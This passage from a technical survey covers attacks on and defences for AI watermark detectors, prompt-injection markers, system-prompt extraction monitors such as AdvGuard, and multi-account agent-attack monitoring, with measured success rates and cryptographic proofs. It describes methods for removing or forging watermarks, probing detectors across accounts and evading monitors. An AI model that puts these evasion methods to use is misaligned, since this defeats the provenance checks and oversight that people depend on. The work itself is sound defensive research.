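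Milis and colleagues measured a simpler use of verdicts. The attacker rewrites a text more and more heavily, or changes one word at a time, and stops when the verdict changes. With red-green and Gumbel-max watermarks that use a single key, this gave the following success rates:

| Attack | Gumbel-max, no access | Gumbel-max, verdicts | Red-green, no access | Red-green, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
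| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Forging by rephrasing | 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Forging by changing up to 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Verdicts helped somewhat with removal, mainly because the attacker knew when to stop, which also kept the rewritten text slightly closer to the original. They barely helped with forging. These figures probably understate what verdicts can reveal, because the attacks didn't use texts near the threshold to learn the colours of individual words.

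Milis and colleagues found that publishing a p-value, the probability that ordinary text would score at least as high, is nearly as risky as publishing a score for every token. An attacker can remove one word, see how the p-value changes, and estimate how much that word contributed. This matters most for forging, because token scores make forging practical.

### Should detectors be public?

A watermark is only useful to people who can check for it. A newspaper may want to know whether a leaked memo came from a chatbot, and someone who receives an email may want to know whether an AI agent wrote it. If each company keeps its detector private, they have to ask every company separately. Milis and colleagues argue that public detectors would let other platforms include these checks in their own tools.

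Companies usually keep text detectors private because attackers could learn from a detector's answers. The criteria for marking techniques in a study for the European Commission (2026) include both how easily people can verify a mark and how hard the mark is to learn and forge.

The strength of the objection depends on the attack and on what the detector returns. Paraphrasing usually removes a text watermark without any queries, so the risk of forgery is a better reason for secrecy, especially if the detector returns scores. For images, past sensitivity attacks suggest that even a yes-or-no verdict can help an attacker remove a watermark with very small changes.

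Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. The provider uses two keys and picks one of them at random for each token. Anyone can check for the pattern made with the public key, while the provider uses both keys for its own verdict. In genuine text, the two patterns should be about equally strong. An attacker who uses the public detector to forge text strengthens only the public one, so the provider can test whether

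T = (public score) − (private score)

is larger than chance would explain. If a text carries too little of the combined watermark for detection, a large negative T suggests that someone removed the public half deliberately.

This catches careless attackers more reliably than careful ones. In the strongest attack tested, the attacker could see token scores under the public key, edited up to 20% of the words and stopped a little past the public threshold. The public detector accepted 99.9% of the forgeries, and 44.7% also passed both of the provider's tests. When the attacker rephrased the text instead of editing words, at most 5.9% passed both. A provider could reduce the risk by publishing only verdicts. But readers who use the public detector still couldn't recognise a forgery themselves, because only the provider can run the test that might expose it.

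Protecting users' privacy can conflict with detecting probes. *VOW* hides the text from the detection service, which is useful for someone checking a confidential document. But the service then can't detect when a user submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same text.

### Who offers a detector

Companies have mostly opened their image, video and audio detectors to the public and restricted their text detectors:

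| Detector | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector (images, video, audio) | Anyone with an account |
| OpenAI's verification tool (images, audio) | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic's text detector | Eligible organisations and selected companies |
| Anthropic's Content Checker (signed labels in files) | Anyone |

According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the SynthID Detector also recognises content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will later recognise content from Apple. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* reports that the detector is free but users have to log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Meta has a separate tool that recognises only images from its latest image models.

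Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*, a Polish news report, adds that the site returns only "detected" or "not detected" and allows each user about ten checks a day. Google says the limit is meant to make it harder to test ways of removing watermarks. At ten checks a day, one user would need about five and a half years to make the 20,000 queries in the linear example, but an attacker with 200 accounts could make them in ten days.

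OpenAI's images carry SynthID too, so an attacker can test the same image with both Google's and OpenAI's detectors. OpenAI also offers developers automated access to verification (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). This helps platforms that check many uploads, but it could also make systematic probing easier.

OpenAI is more cautious about text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI decides on applications for detector access case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the conversation. OpenAI's stated reason for keeping it off the public web is the risk of errors, not probing. Its published results use a target false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, schools that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag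 about 100.

OpenAI also plans to open-source the watermarking technology. This needn't weaken the watermark if the key stays secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, and it would let outsiders measure how much an attacker can learn from each query.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's text detector as a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply. Some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs can also apply. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

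Its file checker looks for a digitally signed label, in a format called C2PA, that files created by Claude can carry. The checker can be open to everyone because checking a signature requires only a public key, so no number of queries would help someone forge one. However, anyone can strip the label from a file, for example by taking a screenshot.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can comply. The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. According to Anthropic, it has around 190 signatories.

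According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final code, signatories agree to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and to provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if their detector is expensive to run.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try each one in turn. They can use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a public signpost in the content, a shared detector, or another equally effective solution. A standard interface or shared detector would also let attackers probe several companies' watermarks from one place.

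The code doesn't require companies to publish their keys or return scores, so a detector that gives only verdicts appears to comply. However, companies must give regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations free access with no limit on volume. These groups have good reasons to check large amounts of content, but unlimited access also lets an attacker collect the verdicts needed for a sensitivity attack. An attacker who took over one newsroom's account could make 20,000 queries without reaching a limit.

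## Which practical measures limit probing?

A detector that catches almost every attack can still fail against someone who keeps trying. CanaryRAG, the canary token detector for document collections, caught 94.1% of attempts to suppress its tokens. If each attempt has an independent 5.9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

1 − 0.941^10 ≈ 46%

If the application closes an account at its first alarm, an attacker needs about 17 accounts on average for one undetected attempt, because the first attempt from a new account goes undetected about one time in 17. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if opening one requires proof of identity, but not if it requires only an email address.

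Closing accounts after an alarm would also harm honest users. CanaryRAG wrongly flagged up to 0.15% of harmless questions. At that rate, an honest user who asked 1,000 questions would have a 78% chance of losing the account. If the application waited for a third alarm, that chance would fall to 19%, but the attacker would need only six accounts. Counting alarms only within the last 100 questions would protect honest users much better, but an attacker who made one attempt in every 50 questions would never reach three alarms in that window.

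The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers who learn from each failure do better, and once a message works they can use it again. A defender can reveal less to the attacker on each attempt, or make each attempt require more resources.

### Fresh secrets and key rotation

Generating a new secret for every request makes anything an attacker learned about the old ones useless. Dorzhiev and Liu generate the markers around a user's text by hashing the time, a session number and a random value, which adds only about 2.7 microseconds per request. In one of their tests, the attacker's text contained imitation markers. The model repeated a real marker in 14 of 30 trials when the markers came from the fixed list in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, and in none when new markers were generated for each request. Anyone who can read all three inputs in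 a log can recompute the markers, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key to the hash.

Changing the secret key doesn't help when an attack can use the key without the attacker knowing it. DataFlip tells the model to copy whatever key is in its prompt, so the same malicious email works just as well after the key changes.

Watermark keys are harder to replace because the detector still has to recognise text marked with old keys. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a forger learns a single key. At most 9% of forgeries succeeded when the forger had up to 100 watermarked samples, but 63% to 79% succeeded with 10,000. A provider might therefore change the key every few hundred answers, though Aremu and colleagues point out that the right number depends on the best attack known at the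 time.

Each old key also gives ordinary text another chance to match by accident. To keep the overall false-positive rate at α with r keys, the provider has to test each key at the stricter rate

1 − (1 − α)^(1/r)

At an overall false-positive rate of 1%, a 200-token text in the earlier red-green example needs 65 green tokens to be flagged if there is one key and 77 if there are 1,000. Adding keys would therefore make the detector miss more short or edited texts, but the threshold rises slowly enough to make rotation feasible.

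### Several watermark keys at once

A provider can also keep a small set of keys and pick one at random for each answer. One key often favours words that another disfavours, so the preferences partly cancel out in the text an attacker collects. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested this on a red-green watermark with an attacker who had collected 2.2 million tokens. Forging succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven.

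The same cancellation helps an attacker remove the watermark. The attacker asks the model many times to continue the same sentence, counts how often each next word appears, and picks a word at random in proportion to the counts. Because the answers use different keys, the counts approach those of a model without a watermark. This worked 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with over seven. Carmona and colleagues note that a single key can have a similar weakness if editing the text changes which words the key favours, since an attacker can then average over many edited versions.

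For text, the extra risk of removal may be acceptable because paraphrasing already removes most watermarks. The averaging attack also takes many queries, at 13 per word or 2,600 for a 200-word text.

Aremu and colleagues add a second rule, under which the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. A genuine answer carries one key's pattern, while a forger who learned from a mixture of answers tends to reproduce several. They tested this with four keys, counting a forgery as successful only if the text was harmful and the detector accepted it:

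| Forging method | One key | Four keys, exactly one match |
|---|---|---|
| Counting word frequencies | 64–87% | 15–26% |
| Training a model on watermarked text | 74–82% | 1–6% |

Against the trained model, four keys still let through 48% to 54% of forgeries without the new rule of rejecting texts that matched several keys, so most of the improvement came from that rule. Pang and colleagues' figure for three keys may be lower because their detector was stricter, allowing one false positive in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

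If a forgery triggers each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it triggers exactly one is

r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The limit on the attacker's success rate is 42% for four keys and never falls below 37%, however many keys there are. The attacker does best with a forgery weak enough to trigger one key on average. The right strength is hard to judge without seeing the detector's verdicts, and Aremu and colleagues assume that the detector is private.

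Four keys are a much weaker defence against an attacker who knows about them, because that attacker can sort the collected texts by key and learn from one group. With 5,000 labelled examples per key, a classifier sorted 92% of texts correctly, and forging succeeded up to 65% of the time. A real attacker wouldn't have labels, but grouping similar texts without them still allowed forging to succeed up to 45% of the time on the SelfHash watermark and 62% on Unigram, which uses no context.

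Using several keys has little effect on honest users. With four keys, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts, compared with none when it used one key. However, someone who combines several genuine answers in one document can also trigger several keys, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reviewing such texts instead of treating them as proof of forgery. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who changes a few words in a genuine answer, because the original key still matches.

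### Less informative answers

A detector that returns only yes or no instead of a score forces an attacker to send more queries, about 20 times as many in the linear example. Pang and colleagues used scores to forge text by writing one token at a time, checking the scores of several candidates and favouring those that scored higher. This succeeded 98% of the time against a red-green watermark, with about three queries per token. But if scores are hidden, a teacher or editor can't tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one.

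Delaying verdicts limits how often an attacker can adjust their inputs, but not how many they can test at once. In the linear example, the attacker needs 20 successive queries for each of the secret's 1,000 numbers but can work on all the numbers at the same time. With a one-hour delay, sending one query at a time would take more than two years, while sending 1,000 at a time would take 20 hours. A delay therefore needs a query limit to be effective. It would also frustrate a journalist on a deadline.

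Another option is to add random noise to the score. If the noise is independent each time, however, an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and average the answers. The true score is the same in every answer, while positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then

standard deviation of the average of n answers = σ / √n

One green word changes the z-score of a 200-token text by about 0.16. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score hides this change in a single answer. Averaging 400 answers reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.05, so an attacker who submits two versions of the text 400 times each can usually tell which one has the extra green word. Averaging also works when the detector returns only a noisy yes or no, because the share of yes answers shows how close a text is to the threshold.

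Pang and colleagues add noise to the detector's output and compute that noise from the text and a secret key. The same text always gets the same noise, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. They set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what an answer reveals. On a red-green watermark with Llama-2-7B, the forging attack's success rate fell from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. With other watermarks and another model, forging success fell to around 20% or less.

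An attacker can still get new noise by making small, irrelevant changes elsewhere in the text, then average over the variants. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who replaces several words at once may also learn their colours, though this takes many more queries. They found the noise less effective against removal, where even nearly random changes can weaken a watermark.

### Query limits

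A query limit makes it harder to collect large samples or run long searches. Pang and colleagues found that forgers did much worse when they could collect less watermarked text. Aremu and colleagues found that forgers improved substantially after 500 samples, which suggests how low the limit would have to be. Many honest chatbot users would exceed that limit.

The protection from a query limit also depends on how easily attackers can get more accounts. If each account is limited to 100 answers, an attacker needs 100 accounts to collect 10,000. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend checking users' identities as well. A limit has no effect on attackers who can practice on a private copy of the detector, as they can with DataSentinel, whose model is public.

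### Watching for suspicious sequences

A defender can look for sequences of queries that resemble an attack instead of limiting everyone's queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for image classifiers. An attacker searching for a small change that misleads a classifier sends many nearly identical images, so the system stores earlier queries and checks how similar new ones are to them.

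*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that honest users also send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. It describes a method that instead flags accounts that send many inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary. This method could suit watermark detectors, because an attacker who uses bisection sends most queries close to the threshold. But a student who checks an essay after each revision could produce a similar sequence of queries.

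*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that evade similarity checks by adjusting the direction and size of each change to keep the similarity below the alarm threshold. A stricter threshold would catch more of these attacks but flag more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks these checks can detect.

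### AdvGuard

Nayan and colleagues' detector, AdvGuard, looks for attempts to extract a system prompt over a whole session. It reads only the user's messages:

1. A trained classifier scores each message separately and can block it immediately.
2. The system compares the meaning of each remaining message with earlier ones and links it to the most similar one, if the two are similar enough. Repeated attempts to extract the prompt form a growing group.
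3. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether the total strength of its links is unusually high.
4. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links to distinguish an attack from harmless repetition, such as editing a letter. If it detects an attack, the system blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four published attacks with harmless ones. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. In tests with real conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of attack messages, and adding the links raised this to 100%. The neural network mainly reduced false positives, from 6.7% to 3.2% on one set of conversations.

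AdvGuard was also tested against two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, that revise their messages after each response. On four small models, these attacks recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard, which took 33 milliseconds per message on average. PromptKeeper, which checks the model's answers and replaces suspicious ones, stopped the attacks about as well but needs control over how the model generates text.

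These attackers adapted to refusals, but the tests didn't include attackers who designed their messages around AdvGuard. Such an attacker could finish before a group reached 30 messages, leaving only the classifier to detect the attack. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that many models reveal a secret after a single request. An attacker could also vary the wording or wait until the system clears its history, which might happen every 24 hours.

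Nayan and colleagues don't cover instructions hidden in documents or attackers who use several accounts together. They argue that spreading an attack across accounts would make it slower and more expensive, but they didn't test this. A false-positive rate of 3.4% would mean 34,000 false alarms per million honest messages, over 20 times as many as in the CanaryRAG example.

### What the Gandalf study found

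Gandalf is an online game from the AI security company Lakera in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed about 280,000 messages from a version of the game that assigned models and defences at random. The strongest defence combined detailed instructions to the model, a search for forbidden words and a second model that checked the conversation. The few players who beat it in open-ended chat had sent an average of 42 messages with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4.

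The long sessions can help a defender, because a message that gets past every check often follows others that didn't. Pfister and colleagues took sessions in which the final, successful message had evaded all three checks, then ran the earlier messages through the combined defence. Closing the session after three alarms would have stopped 75% of these attacks. But the players didn't face this rule, and if they had known about it, they could have been more careful or started a new session after two alarms.

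The cost depends heavily on what honest users ask. Pfister and colleagues tested 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks, such as questions about ciphers or how to protect a password. The combined defence wrongly blocked the following shares:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 32.2% |
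| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

If each harmless message has probability p of causing an alarm, and the application closes a session at alarm number T, an honest session of L messages survives with probability

Σ C(L, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(L−k), for k from 0 to T − 1

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from L, so the formula adds up the chances of fewer than T false alarms. With GPT-4, 20 messages and a limit of three alarms, the application would close 0.6% of ordinary sessions but 93% of sessions made up of borderline questions. A rule that works for a travel assistant could therefore make a computer security help desk unusable.

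Pfister and colleagues propose choosing the alarm limit by weighing the share of attackers stopped against the share of honest sessions completed. With 60% of the weight on stopping attackers, the best limit for borderline questions was two alarms. These shares don't measure every drawback of a defense. For example, detailed protective instructions made the model's answers shorter even when nothing was blocked.

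### Which measures work together

Several of these measures do little against an attacker who can open new accounts cheaply:

| Measure | What a new account gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Fresh secret for each request | Nothing |
| Several watermark keys | More samples, but from the same mixture of keys |
| Yes-or-no verdicts, or noise fixed by the text | More queries, but no extra information from each one |
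| Query limit | A new allowance |
| Closing accounts or sessions after alarms | A clean record |
| AdvGuard | An empty history |

Looking for patterns across accounts reduces the advantage attackers gain by using many of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who divide a hacking task among many accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. Its monitor groups similar conversations from different users and asks a language model to examine suspicious groups. It caught these attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time, and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. Its lead over the single-conversation monitor shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

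Brown and colleagues found that attackers reuse variants of the same message across accounts. This suggests that monitoring for such variants could also help against attempts to learn a detector's secret, though they didn't test such attempts. The provider would have to compare different customers' conversations, which some customers may not accept.

Yes-or-no verdicts and query limits reinforce each other. At ten queries a day, one account could collect enough scores to recover the secret in the linear example in about 100 days, but collecting enough verdicts would take about 2,000 days. Noise determined by the text also works well with similarity checks, because an attacker who tries to average it out must send many variants of a text, which those checks are designed to detect. Query limits also complement the use of multiple watermark keys by making it harder to remove the watermark through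 repeated prompts.

Closing accounts works best when the detector catches most attempts. DataSentinel missed 87% of DataFlip attacks, so even if every alarm closed an account, an attacker would need only about 1.15 accounts on average to get one attack through.

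## Which defences come with proofs, and what do the proofs assume?

Query limits, fresh secrets and account bans make probing harder, but tests of them cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that covers every attacker within stated limits, usually in this form:

for every attacker that takes at most t steps of computation and makes at most q queries, Pr(the attacker succeeds) ≤ ε

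Most of these proofs are reductions, which show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem mathematicians believe to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists. The proofs for HMAC, the message authentication code described earlier, work this way.

A real system can be broken even if its security proof is correct. The problem that the proof assumes is hard may turn out to be easy, or the attacker may do something that the proof's definition of an attack leaves out. Many proofs are also asymptotic. They show that an efficient attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as the key grows, but they don't give a figure for any particular key length. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

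### Differential privacy for the detector's randomness

Hardt and Woodruff proved that an attacker who chooses queries based on a linear sketch's earlier answers can eventually make it fail. A simple remedy for any randomised algorithm is to run k copies with independent random values and use each copy for only one answer. The attacker then never sees two answers from the same random values, but k copies can answer only k queries.

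Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, found a way for k copies to give on the order of k² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Differential privacy was designed to protect people whose details are in a database. An algorithm A has this property if, for any two databases S and S′ that differ in one row, and any set T of possible outputs,

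Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ

With ε = 0.01 and a negligible δ, changing one row raises the probability of any result by at most about 1%. Hassidim and colleagues treat each copy's random values as a row. The published answers then reveal very little about any one copy, so an attacker can't tailor inputs to it.

Their algorithm estimates a number, such as how many different people have visited a website:

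1. The program gives every input to all k copies.
2. It counts the copies whose estimates disagree with the last published answer, adds random noise to the count, and compares the result with a noisy threshold of about k/2.
3. If the count is below the threshold, the program repeats its last answer.
4. Otherwise it publishes a new answer, a noisy median of the copies' estimates.

Repeating an answer doesn't use up the privacy allowance, so the limit applies to λ, the number of times the answer changes. If a count grows from one to a million and the program updates its answer at every 10% increase, the answer changes only about 145 times.

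The square comes from the way small leaks add up. Suppose each new answer reveals at most ε₀ about any copy. The leaks partly cancel, so λ answers reveal roughly ε₀√λ in total, which must stay below a small constant. The noise shifts the median by about 1/ε₀ copies, which must be small compared with k. An ε₀ of around 1/k meets both requirements as long as λ is at most about k².

If constants and logarithms didn't matter, 1,000 copies could therefore give a million new answers instead of 1,000. But with the constants in the published proof, handling a million inputs with a 1% chance of failure takes over a million copies, even if the answer changes only once. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence of how protection can grow than as a design to copy. *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) later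 combined the method with another that has different strengths.

The proof also requires each copy to be right at least 90% of the time on any input fixed in advance. Privacy then ensures that at least 80% of the copies are right on the attacker's inputs too, which keeps the median accurate. A defender could try this with an anomaly detector like KIDS by running many copies with different keys. But an attacker who uses bisection makes the verdict change about every second query, and the guarantee ends once the verdict has changed the allowed number of times. The theorem doesn't directly cover watermarks, because genuine watermarked text depends on the key from the start.

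### Undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes

An attacker can learn which words a red-green watermark makes more common by measuring word frequencies. An undetectable watermark prevents this because, by definition, no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even after seeing many answers.

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) built an undetectable watermark that survives editing. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so the receiver can repair damage. A pseudorandom code does the same, but its codewords look like random strings to anyone without the decoding key. Strings unrelated to the key should also fail to decode.

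A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and the provider can replace these numbers with a codeword. If each word carries one bit and two words are equally likely, the codeword's next bit decides between them. When the model is almost certain of the next word, the bit has little effect, and the detector may read it wrongly. The detector recovers an approximate codeword from the text and tries to decode it.

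The main construction uses a secret list of parity checks. Each check names t positions in the codeword, which must contain an even number of ones. To produce a codeword x, the encoder computes

x = Gs ⊕ e

where G is a matrix chosen so that Gs passes every check, s is a fresh random string, and e flips a few bits at random. The decoder counts the checks that fail. A random string fails about half of them. If the noise and later editing together flip each bit with probability p, then

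Pr(a check fails) = (1 − (1 − 2p)^t) / 2

With 10,000 checks of five positions each and p = 10%, about 3,360 checks fail. Christ and Gunn's rule accepts a string with fewer than 4,000 failures, so the decoder detects the watermark. At p = 20%, about 4,610 checks fail and the decoder misses it. Shorter checks tolerate more damage, but an attacker can find them more easily by trying every combination of positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let t, the number of positions per check, grow slowly with the codeword's length.

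The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). The attacker sees whether many sums of hidden bits are odd or even, but some of these answers are wrong. School algebra would recover the bits if every answer were correct, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors. The proof assumes either that LPN is hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time, or that the ordinary version of LPN holds along with a second assumption, planted XOR. Under planted XOR, an efficient attacker can't tell whether a random-looking matrix hides a short parity check.

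An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the planted XOR assumption was false for the parameters in an earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper. They changed the parameters without losing any results. They also repaired a gap in their argument about long texts, where edits to one block could depend on the codewords in earlier blocks. A provider that relied on the earlier version would have been trusting a faulty proof.

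### How much editing the proofs allow

Christ and Gunn's watermark tolerates random substitutions in any fixed share of the bits under 50%. It also tolerates random deletion of any fixed share under 100%, if the text has few repeated words. In both cases, the remaining text must be long and unpredictable enough.

Insertions and deletions are harder to handle than substitutions because one missing bit shifts all the later ones, so the parity checks use the wrong positions. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the known codes and adds several new ones. The table shows some of the main options. With a public encoding key, anyone can add the watermark, but only the holder of the decoding key can detect it.

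| Code | Damage tolerated | Encoding key | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | A fixed share of substitutions and random deletions | Public or secret | LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |
| Golowich and Moitra | A fixed share of any edits, but each symbol needs many possible values | Public | A type of weak pseudorandom function exists |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | A fixed share of any edits | Secret | Secret shuffling hides a code's structure |
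| Huang and colleagues (binary version) | A share of edits that shrinks as the text grows | Public or secret | LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |

Symbols with many possible values work poorly for language models, because a typical model's text has only about one bit of unpredictability per word. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) avoids them by taking an ordinary code, secretly shuffling its positions and relabelling its symbols. Huang and colleagues consider the assumption behind this method less standard than LPN. Their own binary code could, for example, tolerate 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%) but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

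### Attackers who can query the decoder

Christ and Gunn's original proof covers editing that doesn't depend on the key or on other codewords. A real attacker can collect many watermarked answers and may also have access to a detector. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) give an artificial example of a model that leaves its answer unmarked whenever the prompt contains watermarked text. An attacker who doesn't know any other codewords can't exploit this, but one who has a watermarked answer can get an unmarked one by sending it back as the next prompt.

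A slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code provably survives attackers who have seen many codewords. If the code only signals that a watermark is present, it tolerates changes to any share of the bits below half. No code could do better, because changing half the bits can make a codeword random. If the code carries a one-bit message, the limit is a quarter, because an attacker can build a string about halfway between the codewords for 0 and 1.

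For attackers who can also query the decoder, Alrabiah and colleagues compare the real code with an imaginary one. The imaginary encoder returns a new random string each time and adds it to a list, and the imaginary decoder accepts an input only if it is close enough to a string on that list. A code is "ideal" if no efficient attacker can tell the real code from the imaginary one. Attackers learn almost nothing from querying an ideal code's decoder, because they can already measure how far an input is from the codewords they hold.

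This defeats the sensitivity attacks described earlier. The decoder still accepts a region around each codeword, but for practical purposes the edge of that region no longer depends on the key. When the encoding key is secret, the proof assumes only the stronger form of LPN. If the attacker has the encoding key, the proof covers less editing and treats a hash function as perfectly random.

The limit applies to bits of the codeword, including those the detector misreads in predictable text. An attacker who rewrites the whole text can exceed the limit without learning anything about the key. The proof also doesn't rule out small edits that change the meaning, such as adding "not", because the detector is supposed to accept lightly edited text.

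### Do real systems meet the conditions?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, tested Christ and Gunn's construction at practical sizes. One of their attacks can detect the watermark with about 4 million operations, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Cryptographers usually want an attack to need at least 2^128 operations. For the researchers' removal attack to need that many, a codeword would have to be longer than 16 million bits, but the researchers put the longest output of leading language models at about 33,000 tokens.

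When Wang and colleagues implemented the text watermark on a DeepSeek model, the decoder also couldn't find the watermark at all, because the words were too predictable when the text was of reasonable quality. These results don't disprove the theorem, because it describes what happens as codewords get longer and assumes the text is unpredictable enough. The two detection attacks exploit the public encoding key, so a provider that adds all its own watermarks could make the attacks harder by keeping that key secret.

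Wang and colleagues think pseudorandom codes may still be practical for images, though with weaker guarantees. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from a list of 16,384 random numbers, and the watermark determines their signs. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) showed that such a watermark can be undetectable and still easy to remove. An attacker can estimate the starting numbers from the image and flip the signs of those closest to zero. If removal requires flipping a quarter of the signs, the change needed is about 9% of the list's magnitude. An attacker who didn't know the starting numbers would have to add random noise of the same magnitude as the list.

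The same work proposed hiding the signs with a secret rotation of the list, and proved that an attacker without detector access can then do no better than adding random noise. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) recovered the rotation by sending the detector a batch of queries, which exposed every image because they all used the same rotation.

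Lee and Chang's replacement derives a new transformation for each image from a fresh random value, and uses a long-term secret to hide that value in the image. They proved that

Pr(an attack of size σ removes the mark) ≤ Pr(random noise of size √2 × σ removes it) + a negligible amount

The attacker may collect many images and query the detector, but must choose all the queries in advance and send them before receiving the target image. Lee and Chang argue that this is realistic because an attacker can spread a fixed batch over many accounts. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who tests a change, sees the verdict and tries again, which most public detectors allow. In tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion, the new watermark preserved image quality and survived common changes such as compression, as well as the attack on signs.

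### Detectors without a secret

A detector needs no secret if the watermark is a digital signature. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues hide one inside the text in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023). The program writes a first block, signs a hash of it with a private key, and then writes one more block for each bit of the signature. It rewrites each of these until its hash gives the right bit, which takes about two attempts on average. Anyone can extract the signature and check it against the first block.

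The provider can publish the whole detector, because forging a watermark requires forging a signature. But the watermark is vulnerable to editing. Changing a single word in the first block changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches.

According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the proof guarantees detection only if an unchanged passage of a certain length survives. For blocks of ℓ tokens and a signature of b bits, this length is

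2ℓ(1 + b)

The proof also assumes that each block is unpredictable enough. For 128-bit security, at one bit of unpredictability per word, a block needs about 128 words. With a 512-bit signature, the guarantee would then require about 131,000 unchanged words, which is longer than most novels. Fairoze and colleagues implemented the scheme and reported that it worked as claimed, but an implementation with much shorter blocks would not meet this assumption.

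Christ and Gunn offer a compromise that pairs a robust private detector with a public check. The public check identifies only the provider's exact words, so it fails on edited passages.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) presents a signature that tolerates some editing. The program signs a summary of each block instead of an ordinary hash. Anyone can use this summary to test whether another block differs from the original in more than a set share of positions. The program hides the summary and its signature in the next block. To pass off a very different text as genuine, an attacker would have to forge the signature or find a text that wrongly passes the test for closeness.

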